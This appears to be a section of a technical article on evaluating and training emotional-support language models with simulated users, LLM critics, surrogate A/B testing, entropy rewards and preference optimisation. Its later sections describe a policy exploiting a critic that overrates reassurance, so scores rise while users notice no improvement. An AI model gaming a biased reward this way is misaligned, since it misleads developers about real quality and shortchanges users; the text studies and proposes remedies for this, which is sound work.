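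A test of PP-Rank ranked ten language models using 10,000 votes and 30,000 further prompts that only the model raters had judged. Compared with the weighted votes alone, PP-Rank reduced the average squared error of the scores by 36% and made the confidence intervals 19% narrower. In a version that concentrated votes on finding the best model, it identified that model with statistical confidence in 74% of trials, up from 52%. When the scores came only from the raters' predictions, the 90% interval for the difference between at least one pair of models almost never contained the true value.

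The votes in this experiment came from a reward model, which always picks the same reply from a given pair. People are less consistent, so the gain would probably be smaller with human votes.

Sargent and colleagues also prove that a good rater can't replace human votes entirely. Human preferences are noisy, and if the probability of asking people about some pair falls to zero, no well-behaved estimator of that pair's win rate can improve at the usual rate as data accumulate. In a separate simulation, they used the rater to reduce how many comparisons involved expensive models. A rater that knew the true preference probabilities cut the cost of running the models by 53%. The saving was 41% when the rater's predictions correlated with those probabilities at 0.95, and 14% when the correlation was 0.71 (correlations calculated from the published formula).

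### A/B tests on simulated people

In an A/B test, a developer randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares the results. Simulated users could make such tests much cheaper. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Łajewska, 2026) tried to predict the results of 40 A/B tests using simulated users with personas drawn from records of real behaviour.

Prediction-powered inference would need human ratings of both versions. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) examines when a developer can do without human results for a new test. It treats the simulated outcome as a surrogate, a measurement used in place of the outcome of interest, as some medical trials use blood pressure in place of heart attacks.

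The developer starts with people whose real outcomes *y* are known from earlier tests and simulates an outcome *y\** for each. A calibration function μ(x, y\*) then gives the average human outcome for people with characteristics *x* and simulated outcome *y\**. In the new test, every simulated outcome goes through this function, and

effect = (average μ for version B) − (average μ for version A)

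The estimate is right if two assumptions hold. Surrogacy means that once *x* and *y\** are known, the version a person saw gives no further information about their real outcome. Comparability means that the relation between simulated and human outcomes is the same in the new simulation as in the human data, and that the human data cover the same range of cases.

A preference for one strategy violates surrogacy. Suppose version A asks questions, version B reassures, and the simulated users give both an 8, while people give A a 7 and B a 6. A calibration function fitted to equal amounts of data from both versions turns every 8 into 6.5, so the estimated difference is zero although people prefer A by a full point. Persson and colleagues propose a test that would catch this by checking whether the calibrated predictions are right on average for each version, using people whose data did not go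 into the calibration. Here the predictions would be 0.5 too low for A and 0.5 too high for B. But the test needs human outcomes, so it can't check a version that no one has tried, and passing it on old versions doesn't guarantee that a new one will pass.

Randomness in the simulated outcomes causes a different problem, which more simulation can fix. In a simple linear model, calibration recovers only a fraction R of the true effect:

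R = signal variance ÷ (signal variance + noise variance ÷ K)

If signal and noise are equally large, averaging K simulated outcomes for each person recovers 50% of the effect when K is 1 and 91% when K is 10. Averaging doesn't remove a consistent preference for reassurance.

Persson and colleagues tried the method on 417 headline tests that the website Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015. In each test, one headline was a question and the other was not. GPT-4o mini predicted each headline's click rate ten times, without holding any conversations. Among real readers, the click rate was 0.116 percentage points lower for the questions.

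| Estimate | Effect (percentage points) | Share of the human effect |
|---|---|---|
| Human clicks | −0.116 | 100% |
| Model's predictions, uncorrected | −0.045 | 39% |
| Linear calibration | −0.056 | 48% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

*Shares of the calibrated estimates are calculated.*

Persson and colleagues report that the two flexible methods at the bottom closed the gap. Their estimates no longer differed significantly from the human effect, but still fell about a third short of it. The test was too imprecise to show whether the correction was complete or partial.

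They also derive a limit on the error from human data and simulations that cover different cases. When they compared earlier headlines with later ones in the Upworthy tests, the limit was 3.30. That is uninformative, because click rates lie between 0 and 1, so two estimates of the effect can't differ by more than 2. The actual error was at most 0.00013.

Because a new version can always break the assumptions, Persson and colleagues recommend a small human pilot and give a formula for its size:

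expected loss = (pilot size × cost per person) + (number of users × loss per user × probability of a serious error)

Suppose a wrong choice would cost $0.10 for each of 100,000 users, and a pilot conversation costs $5. If 200 conversations reduce the probability of a serious error from 20% to 5%, the expected total cost, including the pilot, falls from $2,000 to $1,500, so the pilot is worthwhile. If another 200 only reduce it to 2%, the total rises to $2,200. However, the developer has to guess these probabilities before running the pilot. Persson and colleagues conclude that the assumptions are hardest to defend for changes that no one has tested on people, which is where simulation would save the most.

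### Rewarding correct and consistent choices

Evaluators can correct an average score after the conversations are over, but in training the reward itself has to favour the right strategies. Fine-tuning had made Zhou and colleagues' emotional support model both more accurate and more biased, so they tried to reduce the bias with a second stage of reinforcement learning.

For each situation, the model answers ten times. The accuracy *c* is the share of answers with the reference strategy, and the entropy *e* measures how much the ten choices vary. Leaving out a small penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, the reward is

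- c + 1 − e ÷ log(number of strategies), if at least one answer is right;
- e ÷ log(number of strategies), if none is.

If a model chooses among eight strategies ten times and the right choice is always a question, ten questions earn 1 for accuracy and 1 for consistency, a total of 2. Six questions and four reassurances earn 0.6 + 0.68 = 1.28. Ten reassurances earn 0, but five reassurances and five suggestions earn 0.33. The reward therefore favours consistency when some of the model's answers are right and exploration when none are.

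The printed formula can also reward consistent mistakes. A model that is right once in ten answers and reassures the other nine times gets 0.94, while one that is right three times and spreads its seven mistakes over the seven other strategies gets 0.35. The formula also gives all ten answers the same reward, apart from the penalty, but the training algorithm, GRPO, learns from differences between answers to the same input. The researchers must have scored individual answers in some way that the paper doesn't explain.

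The table compares three versions of each model. Each cell gives macro F1, where higher is better, and then B.

| Model and dataset | Fine-tuned only | Then rewarded for correct answers | Then rewarded with the entropy term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ESConv | 22.1 / 1.79 | 26.3 / 1.73 | 26.2 / 1.12 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, ESConv | 21.8 / 1.30 | 22.7 / 1.27 | 24.3 / 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ExTES | 40.5 / 1.06 | 46.0 / 0.65 | 47.5 / 0.64 |
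| LLaMA-3.1-8B, ExTES | 41.3 / 0.83 | 45.8 / 0.75 | 48.8 / 0.73 |

On ESConv, the new reward clearly lowered B without lowering accuracy. On ExTES, rewarding only correct answers lowered B almost as much as the new reward did. The ESConv result is more meaningful because its reference choices came from human supporters, while those in ExTES were generated by ChatGPT. Three annotators compared 50 ESConv replies from the model trained with the new reward with replies from the model rewarded only for correct answers. They were more satisfied with the first model's replies in 41% of comparisons and with the second's in 25%.

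Neither stage used a simulated user or a critic. The model learned from strategy labels on recorded conversations, so the experiment shows that training can reduce a model's existing preference, but not that it can prevent a policy from acquiring one in simulation.

### Learning from searched conversations

Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter*, teach a model which strategies to avoid as well as which to use. Starting from 100 ExTES conversations, they used tree search to try out alternative strategies at each turn. GPT-4o mini did all the work in the search. It played the person seeking help and the supporter, rated the available strategies, and scored the replies from 0 to 4 on empathy, information, resemblance to a human and choice of strategy. The reward was

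(empathy + information + human resemblance + 7 × strategy) ÷ 10 − 3

The search averaged this reward over the simulated turns that followed and kept branches above 0.5. A branch rated 3 for strategy and 4 for everything else would get 0.3 and fail, while one rated 4 for strategy and 3 for everything else would get 0.7 and pass. Whether a branch is kept therefore depends mostly on how GPT-4o mini rates its strategy.

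The search produced 423 conversations with preferred and rejected replies at each turn. The researchers then trained models with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. The table again gives macro F1 and B, here for models trained by updating only a small set of added parameters.

| Model | Untrained | Trained to imitate the preferred replies | Trained on preferred and rejected replies |
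|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 29.8 / 1.18 | 31.3 / 2.65 | 34.5 / 1.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.8 / 2.47 | 21.5 / 2.45 | 23.2 / 2.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 31.3 / 1.33 | 31.4 / 1.55 | 35.8 / 1.23 |

Accuracy improved in every case, but LLaMA's fall in B from 2.65 to 1.11 overstates the improvement. The researchers had merged ExTES's strategies into eight, which makes 2.65 the highest possible B. A model that always chose the same strategy could have an F1 of at most 12.5, so the 2.65 is probably another artefact of the fitting method. The untrained model's B was 1.18, only slightly above 1.11. When the researchers updated all of Gemma's parameters, B was higher after preference training (1.54) than after imitation (1.29).

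Both the training signal and the reference choices involved language models, so higher accuracy here means closer agreement with ChatGPT-generated data. The human evidence is more independent. Crowd workers were more satisfied with the preference-trained model's replies than with the imitation-trained model's in 62% of comparisons, and less satisfied in 19%. They also judged 100 pairs of replies from the search, and considered the strategy in the preferred reply better in 61% of comparisons and worse in 15%. These workers read the replies but were not seeking support themselves.

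### Penalising concentration and combining critics

Zhao and colleagues also told GPT-4o mini not to use the same strategy twice in a row and not to rely constantly on planning with the user. This instruction acts as a simple penalty for concentrating on a few strategies. It may explain some of the variety in their data, but they did not test the search without it.

A more formal penalty adds β times the policy's entropy to the reward, which is mathematically the same as the KL penalty described earlier with a starting policy that uses every strategy equally often. In the earlier example, where the simulation overrates reassurance by 0.1, raising β from 0.02 to 0.1 lowers reassurance's share from 99% to 73%. The same increase would also lower the share of a strategy that really was better by 0.1, so the penalty limits the damage from a biased reward without correcting the bias. In Zhou and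 colleagues' experiments, rewards based on entropy alone gave unstable results and sometimes made a model worse, while combining entropy with accuracy worked best. These results support using a penalty alongside human strategy labels more than using it to repair a critic.

A developer can replace a single critic with several and either average their scores, as with a panel of raters, or take the lowest score. Taking the lowest makes it harder for a policy to succeed with a high score from only one of them. If three critics give a conversation 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the average is 0.67 and the lowest is 0.3. Neither rule removes an error that all the critics share.

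Suh and colleagues used the average of two raters' scores as the reward in training, and it still rose sharply for an assistant that people did not clearly prefer to the untrained one. The researchers didn't train an assistant with only one rater for comparison, so two may still have been better than one.

### Why a correction expires during training

A correction measured before training is based on the conversations the policy was having at that time. Suppose a critic overrates reassurance by 1.2 points and questions by 0.5, and people consider the two equally good. At first the policy reassures in 20% of conversations and asks questions in 80%, so the critic's average error is 0.2 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The developer subtracts 0.64 from every score.

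This correction doesn't stop the policy from learning the critic's preference, because reassurance still scores 0.7 higher. If the policy learns to reassure 90% of the time, the average error rises to 1.13. The corrected scores are then 0.49 too high, so the developer sees an improvement of 0.49 that no user would notice.

Subtracting 1.2 from the scores for reassurance and 0.5 from those for questions would remove the undeserved lead. But "reassurance" covers many different replies. In the human sample, it may have meant a single kind sentence after the user had explained the problem. If the critic overrates a policy that reassures six times in a row by more than 1.2, the correction is too small, and training can push the policy towards those conversations, as it tends to do wherever the remaining error is largest.

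The same critic score now corresponds to a different human score, which Persson and colleagues call a failure of comparability. When they simulated such a change, each shift of 0.1 in the slope of the calibration function moved the estimated effect by 0.075, a quarter of the true effect of 0.30. Sargent and colleagues' weighting doesn't solve this problem either, because it allows for changes in which systems people compare but assumes that the systems themselves stay the same.

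### Collecting new human labels as training proceeds

The remedy is to pause training at intervals, collect human ratings of the current policy's conversations, update the correction or retrain the critic, and continue. A small sample is enough to check whether the old correction still works on average. If the differences between human and model ratings have a standard deviation of 0.95, as in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8, then 50 new ratings give a standard error of 0.13, which is small enough to detect an error of 0.49 easily.

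Estimating a new correction for each strategy takes more ratings. The developer needs about 87 to estimate one strategy's average error to within 0.2 points with 95% confidence, or roughly 700 for eight strategies. At the $5.33 that Dou and colleagues paid for a human tutoring conversation, ten rounds of 700 ratings would cost about $37,000 if every rating needed its own conversation. It would be cheaper to have people rate several strategies in each conversation. Having them read transcripts would be cheaper still, but would correct only the critic's errors and not the simulated user's.

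A narrow policy makes new labels harder to collect. If it asks a question in only 1% of turns, a random sample needs about 8,700 turns to contain 87 questions. Without those labels, the developer can't tell whether reducing questions was the right change. The system therefore has to keep trying strategies it now rarely uses with some testers, and the analysis has to weight those turns by how often they were chosen. In emotional support, this means giving some people replies that the current policy ranks lower.

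Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues collected new human ratings during training, so their experiments don't show how quickly a correction becomes outdated. That probably depends on how far each round of training moves the policy. A strong KL penalty slows that movement, so each set of labels stays useful for longer, but it also limits how much the policy can improve between rounds.
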